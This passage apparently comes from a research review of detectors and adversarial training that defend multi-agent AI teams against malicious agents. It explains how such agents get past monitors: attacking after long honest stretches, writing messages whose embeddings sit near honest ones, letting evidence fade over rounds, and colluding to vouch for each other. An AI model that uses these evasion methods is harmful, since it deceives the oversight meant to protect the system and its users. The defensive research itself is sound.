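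Miao and colleagues also ran BlindGuard with a fixed cut-off instead of a fixed number of agents to flag. Against memory attacks, the attack success rate rose from 8.7% to 15.0% in the random network and from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star, but it hardly changed in the chain or the tree, so knowing the number of attackers had helped in some networks. They don't report changing the number of attackers, so this doesn't test how BlindGuard handles rarer attacks.

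If engineers know the share of attacks and the messages otherwise look the same as in training, they can correct the scores as in the calculation above and choose a cut-off that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. But a malicious agent decides how often to attack. It could behave honestly for months and then send a hundred false messages in an hour. A correction based on those quiet months would make the detector less likely to flag messages just when the attack began.

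### When honest agents change

A detector learns what both honest messages and attacks look like. If the agents get a new task, a software update or a new way of phrasing things, honest messages may change enough that the detector classifies them as attacks.

Fomin's collections include emails from Enron, a former American energy company, which all count as honest. His detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when the training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when he left the collection out. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A new attack can't explain it either, because the test contained no attacks. A plausible reason is that most of the emails left in the training data were malicious. LLMail is entirely malicious, and BIPIA, another collection with emails, is 95% malicious. A detector trained on them could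 easily learn to associate emails with attacks.

A smaller change can also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained probes using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the honest examples. The probes then wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of the instructions in Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions.

Retraining the agents can also change the correct label for a message, because Yu and colleagues base their labels on the action that the trained agents prefer. Suppose a robot at a junction hears that corridor B is clear. Under the old policy, the best action was to enter corridor B, so the message was reliable. After retraining, the robots wait at every junction until a teammate catches up. The message is still true, but entering corridor B is now the wrong action, so the message counts as unreliable even though no attacker has done anything.

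A simpler version of Ben-David and colleagues' bound has a separate term for changes in labels, which they expect to be small in practice. Their example is spam filtering, where people mostly agree on what spam is. There is no similar reason to expect a small term when the labels depend on the agents' own policy. If the messages stay the same but 20% of them change label, any single classifier must be wrong about those messages either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.20.

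Agents that invent their own message code may also invent a different one when retrained, which complicates detection. Yu and colleagues report no test of one team's estimator on messages from a team trained from a different random start.

Engineers can distinguish a change in honest behaviour from a new attack by reporting recall and the false alarm rate separately. If a detector scores each message on its own and the cut-off stays the same, a new attack affects only recall, and a change in honest messages affects only the false alarm rate. AUC can't distinguish the two, because either can lower it. G-Safeguard and similar detectors score each agent partly by what its neighbours write, so a new attack can also change the scores of honest agents, and with them the false alarm rate.

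The remedy is to collect new honest examples whenever the agents change. This takes fairly little effort for a detector like AcMAS, which needs few honest runs, but ADMAC would need new labels and a newly trained estimator after every significant change to the agents' policy. In both cases, someone has to make sure no attacker is present while the system records its examples of honest behaviour.

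### What more attack data can fix

A direct way to counter shortcuts is to train on more varied attacks. If engineers add the attack at (0, 3) to the training data in the two-number example, the widest-margin boundary becomes x + 2y = 3, which gives conflict twice the weight of the mark. But the detector still accepts an attack at (0, 1), which conflicts as much as the original attack and lacks the mark.

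Adding an honest message that carries the mark, at (4, 0), would have worked better. With this message and only the original attacks, the boundary becomes y = 0.5, the mark no longer matters, and the detector catches both new attacks. More varied honest examples can therefore help a detector catch attacks that nobody has collected.

Real detectors also seem to benefit from variety. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious collection and one honest one, whereas Fomin trained on 16 collections at a time. Both studies used the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and both left three of the same collections out of training. Wang and colleagues have two results for each of these three because they tried two malicious collections for training.

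| Left-out collection | Trained on 2 collections (Wang and colleagues) | Trained on 16 collections (Fomin) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (malicious) | 15% or 42% caught | 91% caught |
| HarmBench (malicious) | 8% or 29% caught | 43% caught |
| Dolly (honest) | 6% or 14% flagged | 0.4% flagged |

Fomin's detector did better on all three. The comparison can't show how much variety contributed, because he also used far more texts and a different kind of classifier. Even with 16 varied collections in training, his detector still missed more than half of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

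Training on varied attacks can also reduce the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, because a new attack is then more likely to resemble one in the training data. If λ is large, though, the detector needs a more flexible model or better evidence, such as a second view of the same scene.

More attack data can't correct for attacks being rare. If engineers add attacks without adding honest messages, the malicious share of the training data moves even further from the share in use. More attack data also can't keep a detector up to date when honest agents change, because that takes new honest data. If a malicious message is identical to an honest one and the receiver has the same evidence in both cases, no training data will help the detector tell them apart.

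## What happens when a malicious message resembles an honest one?

A malicious message can escape detection if it is close enough to an honest one in whatever the estimator measures, even if the two differ in other ways. This can look like a failure on a new attack type, but it has a different cause. In the two-number example above, the new attack at (0, 3) was far from the honest messages at (0, 0), and the detector accepted it because it had learned to rely on the wrong number. Better training examples would have fixed that. Now suppose that honest messages vary, with each number anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and that an attack is at (0.1, 0.2). Any boundary that catches the attack will also flag some honest messages, however many examples the detector trains on. To tell them apart, the detector needs a third number that provides new evidence.

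Engineers can't tell from a low AUC whether a detector's training was too narrow or the evidence it needs is missing. G-Safeguard's AUC fell to about 60% when Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) reports about the same figure for an embedding-based score on attacks designed to resemble honest messages. Engineers can find out which problem they have by retraining the detector on the attack it missed. Recall should recover if the original training was too narrow, but if the evidence is missing, recall will stay low or false alarms will rise.

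### Why a detector accepts what is near an honest message

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about detectors that compute a score from a message's embedding and accept the message if the score is zero or higher. The theorem assumes that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, and that every honest message scores at least g, where g is above zero. The detector then accepts any message, including a malicious one, whose embedding is within a distance of g/L from an honest message's embedding. If g = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5.

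To prove it, take an honest message and a second message at distance d from it. The honest message scores at least g, and moving to the second message can lower the score by at most L × d, so

score of the second message ≥ g − L × d

If d is at most g/L, the right-hand side is at least zero, and the detector accepts the message. With g = 2 and L = 4, a message at distance 0.3 scores at least 0.8, and one at 0.5 scores at least zero. At 0.6 the lower limit is −0.4, so the detector might accept or reject the message.

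A detector can therefore accept messages outside the theorem's radius. In the two-number example, the detector's score is 8.5 − 4x − y. Honest messages at (0, 0) score 8.5, and the score changes by at most 4.12 per unit of distance, which gives a radius of 2.06. The attack at (0, 3) is outside that radius, but the detector still accepts it. The theorem also doesn't show that any message inside the radius can do harm, so that has to be tested by experiment.

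The second assumption is strict, and G-Safeguard appears to violate it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it flagged 20% to 26% of honest agents even when the agents worked in rounds, so some honest messages evidently scored below zero. No positive g exists in that case, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply. The proof still works for any single honest message. If one honest message scores 2, the detector accepts everything within 0.5 of that message, however it scores other messages.

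G-Safeguard's score for an agent also depends on what the agent's neighbours write, so a message that looks ordinary by itself could still stand out beside theirs. For such a detector, the distance in the theorem has to be measured after the network has combined the messages.

The proof also applies to numbers other than text embeddings. AcMAS, for example, reads a model's activations and flags an agent when its divergence from the honest profile exceeds 0.12. An honest agent with a divergence of 0.05 is 0.07 below that cut-off. When activations are scaled to length one, two agents' divergences differ by at most the distance between their activations, so AcMAS accepts any agent whose activations are within 0.07 of the honest agent's. The practical question for any kind of evidence is how easily an attacker can get close enough to be accepted and still do damage.

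### Do easy training attacks widen the accepted region?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that when malicious messages are far from honest ones, a detector can classify all its training data correctly without drawing a tight boundary around the honest messages, and that training with cross-entropy can push honest scores well above zero. This claim goes beyond the theorem, and they support it by citing earlier research on how classifiers learn.

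In the two-number example, training the detector on more distant attacks leaves more room around the honest messages, because the widest-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes. With training attacks at (4, 1), the radius is 2.06. If they were at (1, 0.25), a quarter as far from the honest messages, the boundary would be 4x + y = 2.125 and the radius would be 0.52.

However, high scores for honest messages don't prove that the region is wide. If engineers multiplied every score by ten, g would rise from 2 to 20 and L from 4 to 40, and the radius would still be 0.5. Long training with cross-entropy can raise scores this way without moving the boundary. The radius depends only on the ratio of g to L, and Zhang and colleagues report neither number for any detector. For a neural network, L is the steepest rate at which the score changes anywhere, so the guaranteed radius could be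 much smaller than the region the network accepts.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one detector, each on attacks at a different distance from honest messages, and compare their recall on the same inconspicuous attack. Until someone runs this test, the claim is plausible but unproven for real detectors.

### How much the detectors lost

Zhang and colleagues compared one conspicuous attack, of the kind used in earlier studies, with three inconspicuous ones, here called A, B and C. They measured the cosine distance between the embeddings, as AcMAS does for activations.

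| Attack | Malicious and honest agents | Honest agents with the same answer | Honest agents with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.198 |
| A | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| B | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| C | 0.205 | 0.109 | 0.239 |

On average, malicious messages were farther from honest ones than messages from honest agents who agreed were from each other. But under attacks B and C, they were closer to honest messages than messages from honest agents who disagreed were to each other. A detector that flagged agents at that distance would also silence honest agents who disagreed with the majority, including any who were right. The table gives average distances between pairs, but the theorem requires the distance to the nearest honest message, so the table can't show whether the attacks fell within a detector's guaranteed radius.

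The experiments tested two embedding-based detectors. G-Safeguard learns from labelled attacks, while GUARDIAN (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) learns without labels. GUARDIAN compresses a record of the conversation, including the embeddings and who wrote to whom, then tries to reconstruct the original. It gives high anomaly scores to agents it reconstructs poorly, and removes the agent with the highest score before the next round. Zhou and colleagues report detection rates averaging above 80%. In their tests with one malicious agent among four, GUARDIAN raised the accuracy of agents built from GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 42.2% to 57.3%.

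The next table gives accuracy on MMLU for groups built from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Defence | No attack | Conspicuous | A | B | C | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 36.6% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 38.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 30.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% | 30.2% | 35.0% | 32.6% |

G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 points under the conspicuous attack and by an average of half a point under the inconspicuous ones. It helped under attacks A and C, but under B accuracy was 9.4 points lower than with no defence. The figures are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions. Two independent samples of that size would differ by at least 9.4 points by chance less than 1% of the time, but they would differ by at least 4 points, the gain under C, about one time in five.

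Attack B also has the smallest distance between malicious and honest messages. This fits the theorem, though three attacks are too few to establish a pattern.

GUARDIAN did worse than no defence under all three. Its failure is hard to attribute to easy training attacks, because it never learns from labelled attacks. Embeddings that contain too little evidence would explain its results better. Removing the agents it flags probably made those results worse. If GUARDIAN removes an honest agent from a group of four and leaves the one malicious agent, the malicious share rises from a quarter to a third.

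Results for other models and tasks were better. The next table gives accuracy averaged over the three inconspicuous attacks. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Questions | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 58.6% | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 38.3% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 68.1% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 80.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% |
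| Qwen3-4B | BBH | 80.0% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 64.5% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 84.0% | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | BBH | 58.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% |

G-Safeguard helped on GSM8K with every model. With Qwen3-4B, it brought accuracy to within about two points of the 91.2% that undefended agents scored without an attack. Its worst result was with Llama on BBH, where it lowered accuracy by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why GSM8K's mathematics questions were easier to defend, or say whether they retrained G-Safeguard on the inconspicuous attacks. If they didn't, part of its loss could be because the attacks were new to it.

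Xu and colleagues report some contrary evidence. Their prompt injections imitated the format and style of ordinary messages, and G-Safeguard still did well when agents worked in rounds. On CSQA (common-sense questions), it cut the attack success rate from 91% to 19% and raised accuracy from 16.1% to 78.9%, compared with 98.9% without an attack. They did not publish embedding distances, and text that looks ordinary to a person can still have an unusual embedding, so these messages may have been easier to separate from honest ones than those in the other study.

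### The model's uncertainty about its own words

An embedding summarises a whole reply and loses some of the evidence in it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that malicious content often occupies only a small fraction of a reply, and proposes a detector that examines individual words as well as whole replies. Zhang and colleagues use evidence from outside the text.

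A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a probability and picks one. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the model is nearly certain. If four tokens have 0.25 each, it is undecided. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

entropy = −sum over possible tokens of [ probability × log(probability) ]

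The entropy is 0.17 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. The method averages the highest token entropies in a message, and a higher average gives a lower confidence score. For example, if a message has four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4, and the method uses the top two, the average is 1.2. Using only the highest values prevents many easy words from hiding a few uncertain ones.

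The system can withhold low-confidence messages, or pass messages on with their scores and an instruction to discount uncertain ones. The main results don't separate these two options, but they are encouraging. Under the inconspicuous attacks, accuracy was 5.6 to 19.1 points higher than with no defence for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Llama on MMLU, the average rose from 38.8% to 52.7%. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by at most two points.

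The comparison with G-Safeguard is less clear than it seems from these numbers. Under the conspicuous attack, an embedding-based score separated malicious agents from honest ones slightly better than confidence did (0.94 against 0.91 in the first round, apparently as an AUC). Yet accuracy was 62.4% with the confidence-based defence and 42.4% with G-Safeguard, a gap that can't be explained by confidence being the better signal. The gap may come from how each system used its scores, or from how well Zhang and colleagues set up G-Safeguard. Either could also explain part of the gap under the inconspicuous attacks.

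Confidence is also an indirect sign of malice. Earlier research found that uncertain answers are more often wrong, but an honest agent can be uncertain about a hard question, and a malicious agent can be certain. The inconspicuous attacks were designed to get past embedding-based detectors, and the paper reports no attack that also took the confidence score into account, so the confidence-based defence had an easier test than the detectors it beat.

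The defender also needs the token probabilities. Open models provide them, and for GPT-4o-mini the researchers used the ones OpenAI's interface returned. Like AcMAS, the method can't score an agent that returns only text. Xu and colleagues expect activations to be hard to manipulate, because an attacker would have to shift them gradually while avoiding detection at each step, but they describe such attacks as an open challenge.

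### Why the evidence fades

The confidence signal weakens as a discussion goes on. The table shows how well each kind of evidence identified malicious agents, averaged over the inconspicuous attacks. The values are probably AUCs, in which case 0.50 is chance.

| Evidence | Low-confidence messages withheld? | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | no | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
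| Confidence | no | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Embeddings | yes | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Confidence | yes | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Without pruning (withholding the low-confidence messages), confidence was almost useless by the third round. Honest agents read the malicious messages and repeat parts of them, so their own replies come to resemble the attacker's and grow less certain. Pruning from the first round slows this mixing. Waiting for more evidence before acting may therefore make malicious agents harder to detect. The effect was smaller with the conspicuous attack, where, even without pruning, confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 and the embedding score from 0.94 to 0.90.

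Evidence fades faster in denser networks, because each malicious message reaches more agents at once. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the AUC first dropped below a set threshold in round three when each possible link existed with a probability of 10%, in round two at 30% and 50%, and in round one at 70% and above. The final attack success rate rose from 16% in the sparsest network to 48% when every agent could read every other agent's messages.

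A malicious agent with more readers can persuade more of them even if detection stays equally good, so the rise in successful attacks doesn't measure only the loss of evidence. Removing links slows honest messages too, which is a drawback when one agent holds a fact that the others need.

### What no filter can do

More evidence can reduce the problem but not remove it. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter that checks whether agents' observations are consistent with each other. The paper also states that no filter that hardly affects honest agents can reliably catch every possible adversary, because a capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to.

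A short calculation shows how the limit works. Let D be the largest difference between the probability that a malicious message falls in some group of messages and the probability that an honest one does, over every possible group. The messages a filter flags are one such group, so

recall ≤ false alarm rate + D

If D is 0.10 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of honest messages, recall can't exceed 11%, regardless of the filter's design or the amount of training data. This restriction is stronger than the one in the acceptance-region theorem, because engineers can shrink the accepted region with a tighter boundary, but no boundary can separate malicious messages from honest ones where the two overlap.

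D depends on everything the filter reads, including the receiver's observations. For a false report of the prey's location, D can be zero if the filter reads only the message, but close to 1 if it also reads the receiver's observations and the receiver can see the reported square.

An attacker who has to keep D small also has fewer messages to choose from, and those messages may do less harm. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose judging a filter by the damage from the strongest attack that gets past it. Suppose one filter catches 95% of malicious messages, but those it misses can cut a team's accuracy by 40 points. Another catches only 60%, but those it misses can cut accuracy by at most 5 points. The first filter has higher recall, but the team is much safer with the second.

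In one experiment, a team had to cover as much of a map as possible. An attack optimised against the filter reduced the team's performance by 21%, compared with 37% for an attack on a team without the filter. The filter removed some of the attacker's most harmful options but did not stop the attacker.

G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN also look different under the same measure. The table shows each defence's worst result across the four attacks, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

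| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | conspicuous |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 30.2% | B |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 30.2% | B |
| Confidence | 68.0% | 46.8% | C |

Under attack B, both embedding-based detectors gave worse results than no detector. But they raised the worst result across the four attacks by almost nine points, because an attacker free to choose any of the four would have had to give up the conspicuous one.

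These worst cases cover only the attacks that were tested. Testing stronger attacks could lower any of the figures, but no further test can raise them. Confidence has the least certain figure, 46.8%, because none of the four attacks was designed to get past it.

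## Does training against more attackers repair the estimator?

Designers who can't list every attack in advance can train a second model to find them. This attacker learns to beat the defence, the designers retrain the defence on the attacks it finds, and the cycle repeats. Teams trained this way usually resist attacks better, sometimes including kinds they haven't seen before. It is harder to tell whether the estimator improves, because the main studies measure how well the team performs, not how accurately the estimator identifies the malicious agent.

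### A filter that an attacker can learn to beat

In 2022, Xue and colleagues published an early system of this kind, R-MACRL, at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. It starts from their detect-and-repair filter, in which a detector flags suspicious messages and a reconstructor rewrites them. They also train the reconstructor to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little damage. Both networks take only the message as input, whereas ADMAC's estimator also uses what the receiver has seen.

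The attacker learns to lower the team's reward, with a small penalty for straying from the honest message. In a hunting task with three predators and moving prey, it cut the team's return (total reward) by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalized failed catches. A filter trained against this attacker restored the return to near its original level. In a traffic task where cars must cross a junction without colliding, the attack cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%.

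Xue and colleagues then froze the filter in the hunting task and let the attacker keep learning. The return fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. The attacker had only adapted to the filter. It used the same kind of network and had the same goal as before, so this wasn't a new type of attack.

### One round of the game

Retraining the filter on the latest attacker may not help for long, because the new filter can lose its ability to stop the old attack, which the attacker can then reuse. R-MACRL therefore keeps all its filters and attackers and trains each new one against a mixture of its earlier opponents. This method, called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which every gain for the team is an equal loss for the attacker.

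Suppose there are two filters and two attackers so far, and the team's average return in each pairing is as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Filter 2 | 25 | 35 |

The system first finds a Nash equilibrium for this table, a pair of mixed strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The team uses filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 the rest, and the attacker uses each of its strategies half the time. The team's expected return is 30 against either attacker.

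Next, the system trains a third attacker against that mixture of filters. Suppose the team scores 32 against this attacker with filter 1 and 20 with filter 2, for a weighted average of 24 under the mixture. The system also trains a third filter against an equal mixture of the first two attackers, and with this filter the team scores 36 and 34 against them. The system then runs the one missing pairing, the new filter against the new attacker, and the team scores 26.

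| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Filter 2 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Filter 3 | 36 | 34 | 26 |

Solving the larger table gives filter 1 a probability of 40% and filter 3 a probability of 60%, and drops filter 2. The team can now expect at least 28.4 against all three attackers. The third attacker would have cut the old mixture's apparent guarantee from 30 to 24. The rounds continue until training finds no better response for either side or they reach a preset limit.

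If every training run found the best possible response, the final mixture would be the team's best protection against any attacker the network can represent. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses, so the loop can stop while a stronger attacker remains undiscovered.

The table compares the returns of teams that use a single filter with those of teams that use a mixture from the game. Higher returns are better. The StarCraft tasks are small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

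| Task | Single filter | Mixture from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| Hunting, failed catches punished | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| Traffic, easy map | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| Traffic, hard map | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| StarCraft, three Banelings | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| StarCraft, one Overseer and two Roaches | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mixture did better in all six tasks, by about 2% to 11%. With two attackers in StarCraft teams of four, the gains were 2% and 8%.

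These gains are small beside the 20% to 30% that a single filter had lost to the adapted attacker, and it is unclear which attackers the two defences faced in the comparison. Those attackers had probably not learned to exploit the single filter, because its scores in the table are higher than the teams apparently scored before any attack. Xue and colleagues stopped training the original attacker in the hunting task when the return reached 23 in one version and 20 in the other. If those are the 40% and 33% drops, the teams had scored about 38 and 30 before the attack. The obvious test is to freeze the finished mixture and train a fresh attacker against it, as they did with the single filter, but they report no such test.

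### Breeding a varied population

Training against many attackers can still be narrow if the attackers resemble one another. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MA3C, a method that selects attackers for variety as well as strength. MA3C has no separate estimator. Instead, the team itself learns to act well when its messages are altered, so the results show how variety affects a team but are only indirect evidence of how it might affect a trust score.

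Each attacker in MA3C can add a change of limited size to every message in the team. A team of five has 20 one-way channels, which is a lot for one network to control, so the attacker has five cooperating parts, each of which alters the four messages that one agent sends.

The population holds 20 attackers by default. At each update, MA3C picks a quarter of them, trains them further against the current team, and compares each result with the most similar attacker already in the population. It measures similarity by how the team behaves under attack. A network condenses recordings of the team's games into a list of numbers, and two attackers count as similar if their lists are close. If the new attacker is different enough, it replaces the oldest member of the population. Otherwise MA3C keeps whichever of the two does more damage. Until the next update, the team trains against a randomly chosen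 member in each episode.

The attackers in one StarCraft task developed different tricks. One sent the team's two fighters towards a false enemy position, another made one fighter wander off and leave its partner to fight alone, and a third made both do nothing during the battle.

For the main test, Yuan and colleagues trained a new set of attackers that no team had met. A team trained without attacks failed completely in a task called Hallway, where agents must reach a target at the same moment. A team trained on random noise coped well with noise, but this robustness transferred very poorly to the new attackers, which reduced its performance by 0.87 in one version of Hallway. ADMAC's training data included at least one deliberate attack, a gradient attack, as well as random messages.

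MA3C matched or beat the other methods, and it did worse without the rule that favours different attackers. The number of attackers mattered much less. In a task where agents must gather around gold that only one of them can see, a population of five attackers worked well, while a population of untrained attackers did badly. In a StarCraft task, MA3C also kept the highest win rate when the attackers could make larger changes than in training, although every method got worse as the changes grew.

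The new attackers were apparently trained in much the same way as the old ones, and they also added learned changes to messages. The test therefore shows that the team did more than memorise 20 opponents, but not that it could handle a different type of attack.

### Learning whom to suspect

A team trained with MA3C never identifies its attacker. Li and colleagues train agents to identify adversaries, in a setting where the adversary takes over an agent's actions instead of its messages. Before each training episode, the simulator makes one agent an adversary with a probability of 50% and otherwise leaves the whole team honest. Each honest agent has a belief network that uses the agent's observations so far to estimate who is an adversary. The network is trained on the true roles with a cross-entropy loss. The agent bases its actions partly on these beliefs, so it can cooperate with a peer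 it trusts and guard against one it doesn't.

The belief network approximates Bayes' rule, which agents can't apply directly because they don't know how their peers choose actions. In a team of four, each peer starts with a 12.5% chance of being the adversary. If one makes a move that honest agents make 10% of the time and adversaries make 60% of the time, the odds that it is the adversary rise sixfold, from 1:7 to 6:7, or a probability of 46%. A second such move raises the probability to 84%. ADMAC's estimator can't accumulate evidence this way because it has no memory of past messages.

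An adversary trains alongside the agents to minimise their return. It updates more often than they do, so that they train against something close to the worst case.

Li and colleagues prove that such agents eventually do at least as well against a worst-case adversary as agents that rely only on the starting probabilities. If the agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and every possible assignment of roles starts with a nonzero probability, their beliefs converge on the true assignment as time goes to infinity. A policy that is optimal for the true assignment does at least as well as one that compromises between all the possible assignments.

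The theorem allows only one adversary per episode, and its role can't change partway through. The real agents use a trained network, which may be wrong where Bayes' rule would be right. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that beliefs settle within any finite time, so an adversary could ruin the task before they do. Beliefs can't settle while the adversary behaves identically to an honest agent. Another proof shows that the training converges, but it assumes that a stable equilibrium exists. The paper describes a guarantee without such restrictive assumptions as an open problem.

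Li and colleagues ran the test that is missing for R-MACRL by freezing the trained agents and training a new adversary against each position in the team. The agents' return stayed close to the maximum in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle, and was about as high as when they knew the true roles. Agents that trained against adversaries but had no belief network did worse. In one StarCraft battle, two of these agents mistook an advancing adversary for a teammate coming to help and retreated, and the enemy then killed a weak teammate they had left exposed.

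Other tests used random actions, disturbed observations, and adversaries trained against different systems. Across all the attacks, the agents with beliefs beat the alternatives by an average of 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in food gathering and 25.45% in StarCraft.

The tests with disturbed observations are the best evidence of transfer, because the agents hadn't been trained against that attack. Li and colleagues explain that false observations matter only because they change what an agent does, and the training adversary could already choose any action. Transfer failed in the other direction. RMAAC, a rival method trained on disturbed observations, was robust to them but not to adversarial actions. This gives designers a reason to let the training attacker control whatever the other agents finally receive or see, rather than only one way of corrupting it.

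### A later comparison

Ma and colleagues compared R-MACRL and the consensus method AME with their own method, DMAC, which retrains a team to manage without its most important channels. During this training, an adversary blocks channels and is rewarded more when the team does badly and when few channels are blocked. The tests used false messages, an attack type that DMAC had not been trained on.

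The table shows win rates averaged over four tasks and two communication methods.

| Defence | No attack | Random messages | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| R-MACRL | 83.7% | 39.9% | 36.8% |
| AME | 85.2% | 44.6% | 40.5% |
| DMAC | 87.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |

DMAC roughly doubled the win rate of an undefended team under both attacks, while R-MACRL added only four or five points. DMAC may have succeeded because the retrained team spread its communication more evenly, which would reduce the influence of any one false message. With one communication method in the StarCraft task, the busiest channel's frequency fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and the quietest channel's rose from 8.2 to 15.2.

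The comparison is weaker evidence against the game used to train R-MACRL than against its filter. Ma and colleagues describe R-MACRL only as a detector and a reconstructor, and don't say whether they trained it against a growing set of attackers. If they used a single filter, they tested the version that R-MACRL's developers had already shown to be weak.

The learned attack may also have favoured DMAC. The paper calls this attack adaptive, but it describes one defended team as facing "the same attack" as the undefended one. If the attacker didn't retrain for each defence, it was targeting communication patterns that R-MACRL had kept but DMAC had changed. This can't explain DMAC's even larger lead under random messages, which don't target any pattern. Still, without a defence the learned attack did only slightly more damage than random messages, so a determined attacker could probably do much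 more.

### What the extra training costs

PSRO needs more computation each round because each new strategy has to play all the old ones. Starting from one filter and one attacker, ten rounds require 20 training runs and leave 11 strategies on each side. The table of returns then has 121 pairings, and the system has to play enough games to estimate each one. Li and colleagues avoid a growing table, but their agents learn from only one round of play in five in StarCraft and one in ten in the matrix game. The other rounds train only the adversary. DMAC needs one blocking agent for every pair of teammates, which means 45 for a team of ten and 4,950 for a team of a hundred.

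Training against attacks can also make a team perform worse when nobody is attacking. Yuan and colleagues saw this in several tasks when they trained a team against one evolving attacker, even though they kept the attacker's earlier versions in the training pool. Ma and colleagues found in their comparison that R-MACRL lowered the attack-free win rate in six of eight cases, by at most 2.5 points. They attribute a drop in StarCraft to the filter "repairing" messages that were correct.

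The loss is avoidable, though. DMAC raised the attack-free win rate in all eight cases, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. The agents with belief networks did about as well without an adversary as agents trained by a standard method, partly because Li and colleagues saved versions that had become more robust without losing reward in normal cooperation. Other designers could apply the same rule with little extra effort.

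### Attacks the training cannot produce

A trained attacker can search only among the attacks its designers allow. MA3C's attackers can add changes up to a set size. The attackers in R-MACRL don't communicate or cooperate, and Li and colleagues allow only one adversary at a time. So neither R-MACRL nor Li and colleagues' system is trained against two malicious agents that plan a false report together and vouch for each other. More rounds of training would not add that attack unless the designers also changed what attackers are allowed to do.

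The restriction would probably matter more for language-model agents, which none of these four studies tested. An attacker that learns to write better prompt injections still can't plant false records in a database, because it has no access to one. Training G-Safeguard against such an attacker might make it much better at detecting prompt injection but leave it almost as weak as before against memory attacks. To cover both, the designers would need to give the attacker both kinds of access, so they would have to think of memory attacks themselves.

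The successes of DMAC and the belief networks show that the training attack doesn't have to look like the real one. Blocking a channel and falsifying its messages are different attacks, but both hurt a team that depends too heavily on that channel. It is easier to train a whole team to rely less on a channel than to train an estimator, which has to identify the false message. A direct test would be to retrain ADMAC's estimator against an attacker that learns to evade it, then measure recall and false alarms on an attack type that this attacker can't produce.

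## Can an estimator learn from honest behaviour alone?

Designers who train an estimator against attacks have to collect the attacks or build an attacker that can produce them. An anomaly detector needs neither, because it learns only from honest behaviour. It checks whether new behaviour differs from honest behaviour instead of whether it matches a known attack.

In the two-number example, suppose an anomaly detector flags any message whose stylistic mark or conflict with the receiver's evidence is above 0.3, the top of the honest range. Without an example of either attack, it catches the original one at (4, 1) and the new one at (0, 3), which the trained detector accepted. But it also flags the honest message with unusual formatting at (3, 0), and it accepts the attack at (0.1, 0.2).

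### Do neighbours' reports fit together?

In 2020, Mitchell and colleagues built an early filter of this kind for teams of robots. They assumed that designers have no examples of malicious behaviour to train on. The filter relies on nearby robots seeing related parts of the world. If three drones over an airport report tarmac and a fourth between them reports dense forest, the fourth report is suspicious no matter how the attacker produced it.

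Each robot compresses what it sees into a list of numbers and sends them with an estimate of their uncertainty. A Gaussian process models how these numbers vary from place to place. It learns from honest data how closely two robots' numbers should be related, given their relative positions, and it gives a joint probability for several robots' reports.

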